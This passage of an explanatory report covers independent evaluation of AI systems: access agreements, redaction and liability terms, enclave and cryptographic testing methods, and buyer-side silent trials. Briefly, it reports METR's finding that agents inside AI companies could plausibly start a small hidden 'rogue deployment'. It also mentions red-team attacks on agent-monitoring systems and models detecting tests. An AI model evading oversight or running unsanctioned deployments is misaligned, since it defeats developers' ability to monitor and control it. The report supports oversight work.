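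METR obtained an important safeguard, a statement at the top of its report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Anthropic tried another arrangement for its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It gave METR the unredacted text, and METR (2026) commented publicly on the redactions. This works only for passages that have been visibly removed. Anthropic's separate report on automated research, which METR also reviewed, had no redactions, but it relied heavily on internal evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

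A redaction clause that protects both sides could read:

> Within ten working days of receiving a draft, the developer may remove only trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. The evaluator marks each removal and may state whether it affects a conclusion. If the developer does not reply in time, the evaluator may publish.

The deadline should not be a hardship. The longest that METR reports waiting for OpenAI's comments on a draft was five days.

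The developer will also want to correct mistakes before publication, which helps the evaluator too. But OpenAI's comments went beyond factual corrections, and METR edited its report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. A stricter agreement would limit the developer to factual corrections and leave it free to publish its own reply. Each side should see the other's text before publication. OpenAI read METR's drafts, but METR had not seen OpenAI's own account before both were published on August 26.

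### Payment and liability

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or in free use of its models, and promises that no payment depends on the result. METR declines money for these assessments. It says it is funded mainly by donations and refuses those from employees of the leading AI companies. METR could afford this policy in 2026 because donors had committed about $71 million in six months, but few evaluators have such donors. For the others, a fixed fee paid on dates that do not depend on the findings is a reasonable compromise.

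Free model access is less tempting than cash because the evaluator can use it only for the work, but it still makes the evaluator dependent on the developer. At OpenAI, the access came to about $67,000 for each day on site, and a developer could end an inquiry of that size by withdrawing it. Before the work starts, the agreement should commit the developer to providing the full amount.

Liability clauses set out who pays if something goes wrong. A developer wants compensation for a leak, but the loss could far exceed everything the evaluator owns. Unlimited liability would then be worth little to the developer, and even a minor mistake could ruin the evaluator. The two sides can instead cap the evaluator's liability at the amount of its insurance, except in cases of deliberate disclosure. The developer should in turn promise not to sue over tests within the agreed scope, as in the safe harbours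 that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

The model may also do damage during a test. After incidents in outside cybersecurity tests of its models, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would review its terms for such work. The review covers the scope of tests, internet access, isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, conditions for stopping, and how quickly each side must report an incident. Once an agreement settles these points, it can assign the cost of any damage. The evaluator would pay, up to its liability cap, if it broke the isolation rules, and the developer would pay if the evaluator had followed them.

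### Retaliation and future access

A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back, so it seldom needs to sue. When METR worked at OpenAI, the team knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after the next incident. METR acknowledges that this influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. It also praised OpenAI for sharing more data on request and called the exercise an "excellent precedent".

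Critics replied that such an inquiry should not be called independent. They argued that OpenAI had set the dates and could redact the text or refuse access next time, while taking public credit for inviting outsiders. They also objected to the small team, the narrow questions and the use of an OpenAI model to analyse the conduct of OpenAI models. One critic wanted the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, with a law to compel access if companies refuse. Others answered that OpenAI had twice widened the access and that, without the inquiry, the public would have had only the company's version.

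The critics are right about the terms. METR's own statement about its drafting is good evidence that a company can influence a report without redacting anything, and readers can't measure how much it did. But the wider access is evidence that METR had some power too. METR offered to publish using incomplete records if it could say clearly that they were incomplete. OpenAI accepted and later supplied a nearly complete set. The right to describe a test's limits may therefore be the most valuable right an evaluator can obtain, because a company that dislikes the description can respond by improving access.

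METR's later work gives some idea of how companies react to criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly argued that Anthropic's report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected to how Anthropic had used a staff survey. Anthropic still let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's next risk report. In October, OpenAI had a METR employee and a Redwood employee spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its own agents. METR published the results of all this work. Neither company ended METR's access, but a less prominent evaluator might be treated worse.

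An access agreement can keep a developer from dropping an evaluator because it dislikes the findings. It can cover several assessments over, say, two years, and let the developer end it early only for listed breaches, such as a leak. The evaluator could then write a critical first report without losing access for the second. The developer could still remove an evaluator for misconduct, as long as it gives its reasons in writing.

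### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had negotiated broader terms earlier in the year. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report (May 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their staff used AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how some companies also told it about incidents they had not made public. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and tried to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents.

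METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to become substantially more plausible within months.

Unlike the usual pre-launch test, which assesses one product on its release date, METR's report assessed what was happening inside the companies over February and March. METR therefore did not have to schedule its work around a launch. METR says the depth of its access let it reach a conclusion without the caveats its earlier projects needed. This is METR's assessment of its own work, and readers cannot check the non-public evidence behind it.

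Each company received a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's copy of METR's announcement. In practice this is close to the redaction right at OpenAI, since both let a company keep facts from readers but leave the conclusions to METR. The main difference is that METR could ask about patterns, motives and safeguards in the company-wide assessment, while the July agreement with OpenAI restricted or excluded all of these. However, METR's main conclusions describe the four companies together, which probably made it easier for them to agree but means a customer learns less about any one of them.

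METR hired a law firm for these negotiations to advise it on the structure of the project and on the agreements (Neal & Leroy, 2026). A small evaluator may lack the money for lawyers and the bargaining power to refuse a developer's standard contract, which is a good reason to have standard terms that favour neither side.

### What companies and evaluators propose

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the leading developers, reported its members' view of third-party assessments. It distinguishes three reasons to bring in outsiders: to confirm the developer's own tests, to try different methods, and to supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. An assessor who confirms earlier tests mainly needs the original documents and perhaps a nearly identical model on which to rerun the tests. One who tries different methods needs more time with the model itself.

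The report recommends giving assessors only the "minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. It also recommends that assessors show they can keep information secure before they receive any. The Frontier Model Forum presents these as practices that various members use or have considered, so an evaluator cannot hold a company to them unless the contract includes them.

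Evaluators proposed their own terms in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside organisations to work inside the companies. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators who work inside a company to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data. They also want these evaluators to be able to speak privately with staff and report directly to the company's board. Under their proposal, companies would host several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

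| Term | Companies' report, 2025 | Open letter, 2026 | Investigation at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | The minimum necessary | Equal to that of senior staff doing similar work | Records on request; no queries to the main model |
| Control of the text | No rule | The evaluator | METR, with OpenAI's comments and redactions |
| Grounds for redaction | No list | Critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety | Anything non-public except scope and terms |
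| Payment | Calls for sustainable funding | Nothing that depends on the findings | None, but free use of models |
| Retaliation | No rule | Protection from lawsuits and from loss of funding | None reported |

The two proposals are more alike than the table makes them look. Both call for technical expertise, independent judgement and a clear account of methods, and both allow a company to protect its intellectual property. They differ over who has to justify an exception to the default. The companies' approach requires the evaluator to explain why it needs a file, while the letter's requires the company to explain why the evaluator should not have access to a file that the company's own risk staff can open.

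The letter's default suits a broad inquiry, in which nobody knows beforehand where the problem is. It is excessive for a hospital checking one alert, and a small vendor could hardly afford to host several teams. It also would not have closed the main gap at OpenAI, because a right to equal access would have given METR no access to the research model if the company's own researchers had none.

The signatories point to AEF-1 as an example of terms that companies and evaluators could standardise. METR (2025), some of whose staff contributed to AEF-1, describes it as a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Its early adopters include three evaluators: METR, which adopted it for the Frontier Risk Report; Transluce, a research organisation that has used it for an evaluation concerning mental health; and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. A standard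 that evaluators adopt on their own can help them refuse bad terms, but it binds a developer only when the developer signs an agreement that includes it.

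## Protecting secrets without shrinking the test

An access agreement lets a developer sue an evaluator who leaks a secret, but winning does not make the information secret again. Developers therefore hold back some files even from evaluators who have signed one. Several methods let an evaluator test such files without taking a copy. They differ mainly in who controls the computer that runs the test, which matters because that party can usually read whatever is on it and could fake the result.

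### Review on the vendor's premises

In the simplest method, the evaluator goes to where the files are kept. OpenMined describes a strict version, which the US government uses for sensitive statistical records. A researcher with special sworn status enters a secure building without any electronics, analyses the records on a computer there, hands over the analysis code and leaves without the results. An employee then reviews the project and, if it passes, runs the code and sends the researcher the output.

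AI developers have used looser versions, such as METR's visits to OpenAI. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving access to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. The evaluator then depends on the summaries, so at least one member of the team should compare a random sample of them with the originals.

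A locked room protects a model's weights better than its training methods, because nobody can memorise billions of weights, but an evaluator can easily remember a clever method and might later work for a competitor. The vendor therefore has to trust the evaluator's discretion. The vendor also sees which files the evaluator opens, and so learns something about the test.

The evaluator has to trust that the computer in the room holds the real model and complete records. A hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file, helps verify the model. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, so the evaluator can compute the hash of the tested model and later compare it with the hash of the product. No such check exists for records that the vendor never put on the computer.

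On-site review suits open-ended questions, because the evaluator can follow up on a surprise straight away. It costs mostly people's time, on both sides.

### Sealed programs and NIST's face-recognition tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests vendors' face recognition programs on its own computers, using photographs that the vendors never see. Vendors submit their algorithms as compiled machine code, which runs normally but is hard for a person to read. NIST's published rules specify how a program must take in photographs and return results, and they forbid it from sending data out. NIST publishes the test results under the vendors' names.

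For a 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST ran 189 face-recognition algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. NIST used the same photographs for every algorithm, so buyers could compare products. Without the training data, NIST could measure these gaps but not trace their causes.

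The vendor has to trust NIST not to reverse-engineer the program, and buyers have to trust that the vendor submitted the program it sells. The test photographs came from sources such as police files, visa applications and border crossings. The results are weaker evidence of how well the program works with a shop's ceiling camera, or how well a police officer judges a list of possible matches.

Running costs are modest because these programs work on ordinary processors. A large language model needs far more computing power, and the laboratory would have to hold its weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights so that test questions could stay secret.

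### Remote queries that return approved results

With PySyft, OpenMined's software for remote analysis, the vendor keeps its records on its own server and gives the evaluator made-up records in the same format. The evaluator uses these to write and debug the analysis code, then submits it. If the vendor approves the code, it runs on the real records and the evaluator downloads the result. Unlike an ordinary programming interface, PySyft lets the evaluator propose questions that its designers did not foresee. NIST has agreed to use PySyft in AI evaluations.

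A hospital could learn how staff elsewhere responded to a vendor's sepsis alerts by submitting code to run on other hospitals' patient records. The code would calculate the number of alerts, the share that led to treatment and the typical delay, and the hospital would never see the records themselves. These figures would help it estimate whether the alerts will change care on its own wards.

Answers that a vendor approves individually can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose the vendor reports 41 sepsis cases among 500 patients, and 40 when one man is left out. Together, the two counts reveal that he had sepsis. The vendor therefore has to check each request against earlier ones, which takes staff time and gives it an excuse to refuse.

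The vendor also reads the code, so it learns what the evaluator is looking for. Because the vendor runs the server, the evaluator has to trust the vendor that the code ran on the real and complete records.

### Secure hardware

An enclave is a protected part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner cannot normally read. It lets two parties combine their secrets without showing them to each other. A test goes roughly like this:

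1. One party rents a computer with an enclave and starts the agreed software. The only special power it gains is the power to switch the enclave off.
2. The chip computes a hash of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Both parties compare this signed statement, called an attestation, with the hash they expect.
3. The developer sends in its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
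4. Both parties approve the code that will run.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties agreed should get them, and shuts down.

The developer's code for running the model may also be secret, which makes the fourth step harder. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting a party black out parts of its code as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator can approve the code without reading all of it.

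The cloud company that owns the computer could cheat only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer or finding a flaw in the chip. Researchers have found several such flaws. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests repeating a test on chips from different manufacturers, so that readers can choose which result to trust. The paper acknowledges that one compromised chip would then be enough to leak the secrets.

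Schnabl and colleagues also measured the cost and speed of using an enclave. They tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Their enclaves, rented from Amazon, could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs language models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in an enclave, against $0.12 on a GPU outside one. At the measured speeds, it would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost, and the rest of the increase came from not having a GPU.

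The enclave's limited memory also forced the researchers to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the full version scored 58.9%. An attestation can prove that one version was made from the other, but not that the two behave alike, so a buyer of the full model would have received the compressed model's score.

Newer GPUs have built-in enclaves, which largely removes the need for compression. NVIDIA, which makes these GPUs, puts the computing overhead below 5%. Agreeing on the test takes longer than running it. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues timed a 2024 rehearsal by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The rehearsal used a small public model and five rows of biology data as stand-ins for real secrets. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call,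 including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the data and run the test.

At that rate, approving new code for each of 40 follow-up questions would take about 18 hours. An enclave therefore suits a fixed set of questions better than an investigation whose next step depends on the last answer.

### The Gemini trial

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google had let outsiders test a proprietary model on secret questions inside an enclave. Evaluators normally send their questions to the developer's servers, where they may end up in training data, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

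AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the engineering consortium MLCommons, that no model had ever processed. They covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own questions about harmful content in the Singaporean context.

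Google streamed the model's weights into an enclave on an NVIDIA GPU in its own cloud. AVERI encrypted its questions and decrypted the model's answers, which its staff graded. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the questions nor the answers, and the evaluators did not see the weights.

Both evaluations ran successfully. Trask and colleagues published no scores or timings, so the trial is evidence that the method works but not that the model is safe. The trial also fell short of the full design. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything that handled its questions, because replacing Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to check that it matched the published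 source.

In the trial, Google was the developer under test, owned the computer, and confirmed that it was running the right software. The usual argument for enclaves assumes that the cloud company has little reason to help either side cheat. The trial is good evidence that enclaves can prevent accidental leaks, but weaker evidence that they can stop a determined developer. A neutral cloud company and independent verification of the attestation would help, and neither requires a scientific advance.

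Hospitals face a similar problem, since they cannot freely send out patients' records and vendors will not hand over their models. MLCommons also runs MedPerf, a platform that tests medical models on data that stays at the hospital. It has tested encrypted imaging models in a Google enclave. With such an arrangement, a vendor could no longer cite secrecy as a reason to test on its own cases instead of the hospital's patients.

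### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. Before the test, the vendor publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights in advance, much as a hash does. The evaluator then sends a question $x$. The vendor returns an answer $y$ and a proof that

$$y = F(W, x, r),$$

where $W$ stands for the committed weights, $r$ for an agreed random seed and $F$ for the model's calculation. The evaluator checks the proof without having the weights. If the vendor uses a different model or alters the answer, the check will almost certainly fail. A proof is "zero-knowledge" if it also reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement.

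These proofs used to be impractical for large models, but they have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. This took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6.4 cents. Proving a test of 1,000 questions of that length would take about 26 hours and cost $64, which is negligible compared with the price of an audit. Proving every reply from a popular chatbot would be far too expensive.

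Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits only open-weight models. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. Solberg reports that it works on a version of Llama 4 with about 400 billion parameters, but that each proof checks only one token by default.

A weakness of both systems is that the proof covers a whole-number copy of the model, because proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic and commercial models run on rounded decimals. Solberg's copy picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, the copies scored up to 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A developer could avoid this mismatch by selling the copy itself.

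*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proposes checking random samples of the original model's calculations, with an allowance for rounding. At the default settings, this guarantees detection only if at least half of some part of the computation, or half of the generated tokens, breaks the rules. Stricter settings need more samples and more computation. Song demonstrated the full method mainly on very small models.

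Proofs also protect the evaluator's questions less well than enclaves do. Wang (2026) notes in *NanoZK* that the vendor still sees the prompt in one proof-based system. The vendor cannot tune the tested model to the questions, because it committed to the weights before seeing them, but it can train its next model on them. An evaluator who uses proofs therefore needs new questions for each test.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) extends the technique to training data. Its system, ZKAudit, lets a developer prove that a hidden model was trained on a hidden dataset and that the dataset has a certain property. An evaluator could use such a proof to confirm, for example, that the data included enough patients over 80. The proof would not show that the hospital had recorded their ages or diagnoses correctly.

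### Real use, later versions and publication

All of these methods can be applied to a badly chosen test. A cryptographic proof could correctly show that 90% of the earlier sepsis detector's alerts were right on a test set where half the patients had sepsis, but that figure would still mislead a hospital where sepsis is rare. Secrecy also does not stop a model from detecting that it is being tested, because the model still has to process the questions.

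A vendor can also run many honest tests and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tried 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the top score. If all 27 had been equally good, chance alone would have put the best score about two standard errors too high on average. An enclave would not have prevented this, because it only ensures that each test runs correctly. Schnabl and colleagues' design sends every result to a public log, which would expose this selection if the developer had to run all its tests that way.

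None of the methods shows by itself that customers get the model that passed. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the enclave serving customers compare its model's hash with the audited model's hash and not start if they differ. Each reply would then come with a signed record linking it to the audit result. The developer would have to run its product in enclaves. Some companies already offer such services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes one from Microsoft with a public list of the approved versions of the model, the software and the standing instructions.

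*TOPLOC* describes a check that needs fewer resources, storing 258 bytes of evidence for every 32 tokens of model output. In its creators' tests, it caught every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. But Song notes that only someone with the model's weights can run such checks, so a customer of a closed model would need a trusted third party to run them.

A vendor can still forbid publication, whichever method the evaluator uses. In an enclave, the parties decide beforehand who receives the result, and a vendor could insist on being the only recipient. NIST's face-recognition tests avoid this problem because vendors accept publication when they enter. Other evaluators need the right to publish written into their access agreements.

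The best method depends on the question and on whom the parties already trust. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits, sampled checks for high-traffic services, and secure hardware where both sides trust the manufacturer.

| Method | What stays hidden | Who must trust whom | What it can establish | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
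| On-site review | The evaluator keeps no copy, but sees the files | The vendor trusts the evaluator's discretion; the evaluator trusts that the files are real and complete | Answers to open-ended questions, including causes | Six days on site for three researchers at OpenAI |
| Sealed program | Source code from the laboratory; test data from the vendor | The vendor trusts the laboratory not to take the program apart | How submitted programs compare on the same data | Adapting the program, and the laboratory's computers |
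| Remote queries | The records, but not the evaluator's code | The evaluator trusts the vendor's server | Totals and error rates from private records | Staff time to review each request |
| Secure hardware | Weights and questions | Both trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever verifies the attestation | What the loaded model answered | Under 5% extra computing on a GPU, by NVIDIA's figure; about 27 minutes to agree on one small test |
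| Cryptographic proof | Weights, if the proof is zero-knowledge; not the questions | Neither has to trust the other about the calculation | What the committed model answered, usually as a whole-number copy | 41 to 50 times the model's running time with Sable |

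## Testing a vendor's system from the buyer's side

Most buyers can learn a great deal about a system without an enclave or a cryptographic proof, because they have records of their own cases. If the contract allows it, a hospital can compare each sepsis score with the patient's outcome without seeing the vendor's code.

These records have gaps, though. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have done so. An employer never sees rejected candidates at work, so its records may look excellent even if a hiring tool turns away good people. To find such errors, the employer has to let recruiters decide without the tool for a while, or hire a few candidates the tool ranked low.

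### How banks test models they cannot open

In 2011, US bank supervisors told banks to validate the models they bought on the same principles as the models they built, in joint guidance known as SR 11-7 (OCC, 2011). Vendors were to supply evidence of how they had developed the product, their test results and a clear account of its limits. A bank that could not see the code might have to "rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking", and it was to keep checking the model against the bank's own outcomes.

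Sensitivity analysis means making small changes to the inputs and watching the output. If a 1% rise in an applicant's income moves the predicted risk of default from 3% to 9%, the model is unstable. Benchmarking means running a second model on the same cases and comparing the results. A mismatch does not show which model is wrong, and the OCC warned that a close match can give a bank false comfort. For example, two models trained on data from years of low unemployment could produce similar predictions and both fail in a recession.

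Banks also compare forecasts with what later happened, which they call back-testing. Suppose a vendor's model gives each of 5,000 loans a 2% chance of default. The bank should expect about 100 defaults, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{5000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 9.9,$$

so the number should fall between about 81 and 119 in 95% of cases. If 150 borrowers default, the model probably understates the risk. The calculation assumes that borrowers default independently, though, and a factory closure can ruin many of them at once, so the true range is wider.

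The 2011 guidance also asked banks to study overrides, cases where staff ignored or changed the model's output. If overrides consistently improve on the model's output, the model probably needs revision. A hospital could apply the same test to alerts that nurses dismiss.

On April 17, 2026, the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance acknowledges that a bank might not receive a vendor's code, data or method, but still calls for someone, inside or outside the bank, to validate the product. It is looser than SR 11-7 because it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and describes "sound practice" where the old text said what banks should require from vendors. Under the new guidance, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act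 if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists "streamlined expectations" for validating vendor models among the main changes.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that summarises loan files. The bank has to decide for itself which controls suit the chatbot. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the supervisors plan to request information about generative and agentic models. Meanwhile, older testing methods still work; for example, the bank could reword a loan file without changing any facts and see whether the chatbot's summary changes.

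### Rights to secure before signing

*We're Not Done Yet*, from MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government, notes that vendors keep their training and validation processes private unless the contract says otherwise. Two recent federal documents contain terms that other buyers can copy.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), requires federal agencies to test proposed products before choosing one, as far as practicable. Their contracts must also let them evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months. The memo applies to renewals and to contracts from solicitations issued since about the end of September 2025. It does not cover intelligence agencies, national security systems or ordinary office software that happens to contain AI.

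The other is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies. According to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, it took effect on October 19, 2026, with some changes that industry groups had asked for. It covers products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data, so it doesn't cover a risk score built from decision trees. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking. A benchmarking ban in such terms should therefore not stop an agency from running the tests that the clause allows.

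*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies borrow the clause's structure. The next table combines the clause's terms, as Zava describes them, with those of the memo.

| Right | Federal term | What a buyer should add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on local cases | Memo: the agency defines the data, keeps it from the vendor and makes it resemble real use. GSA clause: the agency can run its own benchmarks on the system as configured for its users | A live data feed, so that a silent trial is possible |
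| Sharing with an outside evaluator | Memo: the contract must not stop the agency from disclosing test results internally | Permission to share data and results with an evaluator the buyer chooses |
| Publishing | The memo protects internal disclosure only | A right to publish after the vendor has had time to comment |
| Logs | GSA clause: a summary of the system's steps, the models it used and the sources it retrieved | Raw scores with times and version numbers |
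| Notice of updates | GSA clause: within seven days of identifying a change that makes the system worse | Notice before any planned change |
| Retesting | GSA clause: reasonable efforts to give access to a replacement model for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | Enough time for the buyer's own cases to accumulate |
| Exit | Memo: encourages a return to the previous version if a new one fails, and criteria for ending use | A number that triggers the right, and no exit fee |

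A weak point in the memo's testing rules is that an agency may let the vendor do the testing, provided the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. This helps a small agency with no data scientists, but it lets the vendor choose the method again.

Notice given within seven days of identifying a problem may also come after the change has affected people. An earlier draft of the GSA clause went further on planned changes, requiring at least 30 days' notice of any material change (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The same draft let the government test without warning, using benchmarks it did not have to reveal in advance, which makes it harder for a vendor to prepare for the questions. It also exempted trade secrets from its documentation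 duties (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). That exemption does little harm to a buyer who can test the running system, but it can stop the buyer from finding out why the system fails.

A hospital's clause on testing and exit could read:

> The buyer may run the system on its own cases before and after launch and share the results with an evaluator it chooses. The buyer or the evaluator may publish the results after giving the vendor 30 days to comment. If fewer than 15% of alerts are correct in two quarters in a row, the buyer may end the contract without paying a fee.

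The "two successive quarters" requirement protects the vendor from bad luck. Suppose the system sends 200 alerts a quarter and 20% are correct in the long run. Chance alone would push the share of correct alerts below 15% in about 3% of quarters, so a single-quarter rule would have nearly a 30% chance of penalizing the vendor during a three-year contract even if the product had not changed. Requiring two bad quarters in a row cuts that chance to about 1%. If the true share fell to 10%, the rule would still trigger within the first two quarters about 97% of the time.

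### A silent trial, step by step

A hospital could run a silent trial, with the scores hidden from the staff treating the patients, like this:

1. The hospital fixes the version, the definition of sepsis and the pass mark, then connects the system to its live records, so that it receives each blood result when the ward does.
2. The hospital stores every score with its time and inputs. Without the inputs, nobody can later tell a weak model from a broken data feed.
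3. Doctors who have not seen the scores decide which patients had sepsis and when it began. They also review a random sample of patients whom the system did not flag, because otherwise the hospital would not find the cases that both the system and the ward missed.
4. The hospital chooses an alert threshold using the first half of the trial and measures the alerts on the second half, so that it does not tune and score the system on the same patients.
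5. If the results meet the pass mark, the hospital shows the alerts to staff on a few wards and counts how many lead to treatment. The remaining wards continue without alerts, for comparison.

The method also suits chatbots. A benefits office could have a chatbot draft answers but not send them, then ask experienced staff to grade them alongside their colleagues' answers without knowing which are which.

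A large buyer can measure how well a vendor's model performs before putting it into use. Mass General Brigham ran Epic's sepsis model silently and found, before any nurse had received an alert, that it did much worse among admitted patients than across all visits. The 198,494 visits included 5,832 cases of sepsis by the research definition, enough to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within about 1.3 percentage points.

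Smaller hospitals have to wait longer for a usable answer. To measure a sensitivity $s$ to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

$$n = s(1-s)\left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2$$

cases of sepsis. For a sensitivity of 60% and a margin of 10 points, that is 92 cases. A hospital with 1,000 visits a month and the same rate of sepsis as Mass General Brigham would see about 29 cases a month, so it needs a little over three months. A margin of 5 points takes 369 cases, or more than a year.

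The GSA clause's testing windows are long enough for an office that processes thousands of documents a week, but much too short to test detection of a rare event. By the same arithmetic, the smaller hospital could measure a new model's sensitivity only to within about 18 percentage points in 30 days, and about 25 in 15 days. The hospital can avoid this problem by keeping the cases from its silent trial and running the new version on them, which may take an afternoon. MITRE reports that some agencies forgot to hold back any data from vendors, which left them without a test set.

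The stored cases have to stay out of the vendor's training data. OMB requires keeping the data from the vendor, but this is hard when the model runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor could see every case during the test. The OMB memo gives some protection by banning the use of non-public agency data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. A buyer should also keep its own testing software. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026. As Zava points out, OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation service to shut down the same day, so a company that used that service to compare replacements would have had to rebuild its tests in the same two months.

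Stored cases become outdated as patients and treatments change, so a buyer should also run the old and new versions side by side on live cases when it can. The 2011 bank guidance recommended this for any adjusted model. If the new version does no better than the old one, the bank should not simply switch.

### What public agencies do not know about their own systems

In their 2024 inventories, US federal agencies had to state for the first time whether they had documentation and source code for the AI they used. Gizmodo analysed the answers in *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems*. Of 1,757 systems, 227 were likely to affect people's rights or safety, and more than half of those were built entirely by commercial vendors. Agencies had no access to source code for at least 105 of the 227 and gave no answer for another 60. For at least 25, they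 reported that no documentation existed on the training and evaluation data.

Customs and Border Protection and the Transportation Security Administration had no documentation on the quality of the data behind algorithms that scan travellers' bodies for threats. The Veterans Health Administration, which was acquiring a tool to predict chronic disease, said it was "unclear how the company obtained the data" from veterans' medical records.

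The agencies reported these figures themselves, and several departments, including Justice, had not yet published their inventories. Some of the systems were still in development. An agency can measure a scanner's error rate without the source code by sending people through it with and without hidden objects. Missing data documentation is a more serious problem than missing source code, because without it the Veterans Health Administration cannot tell which veterans' records the company used for training, and so which veterans to leave out of its own test.

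Vendors told Gizmodo and the government that agencies should usually be satisfied with scorecards, which describe a model's data and techniques without revealing trade secrets. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed any request for specific training data. Cari Miller, who co-founded the non-profit AI Procurement Lab, called scorecards "not a bad starting point, but only a starting point". A scorecard may be enough for an agency that tests the system thoroughly on new cases of its own, but not for one that relies on the vendor's results.

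Federal policy has since shifted in vendors' favor on documentation. The Biden administration's rules required contracts to give agencies the information they needed about a model, which could include its code. The 2025 memo that replaced those rules encourages agencies to seek documentation and tells them to ask for enough information to assess high-impact uses. But it puts more emphasis on testing, and agencies need skilled staff to do that.

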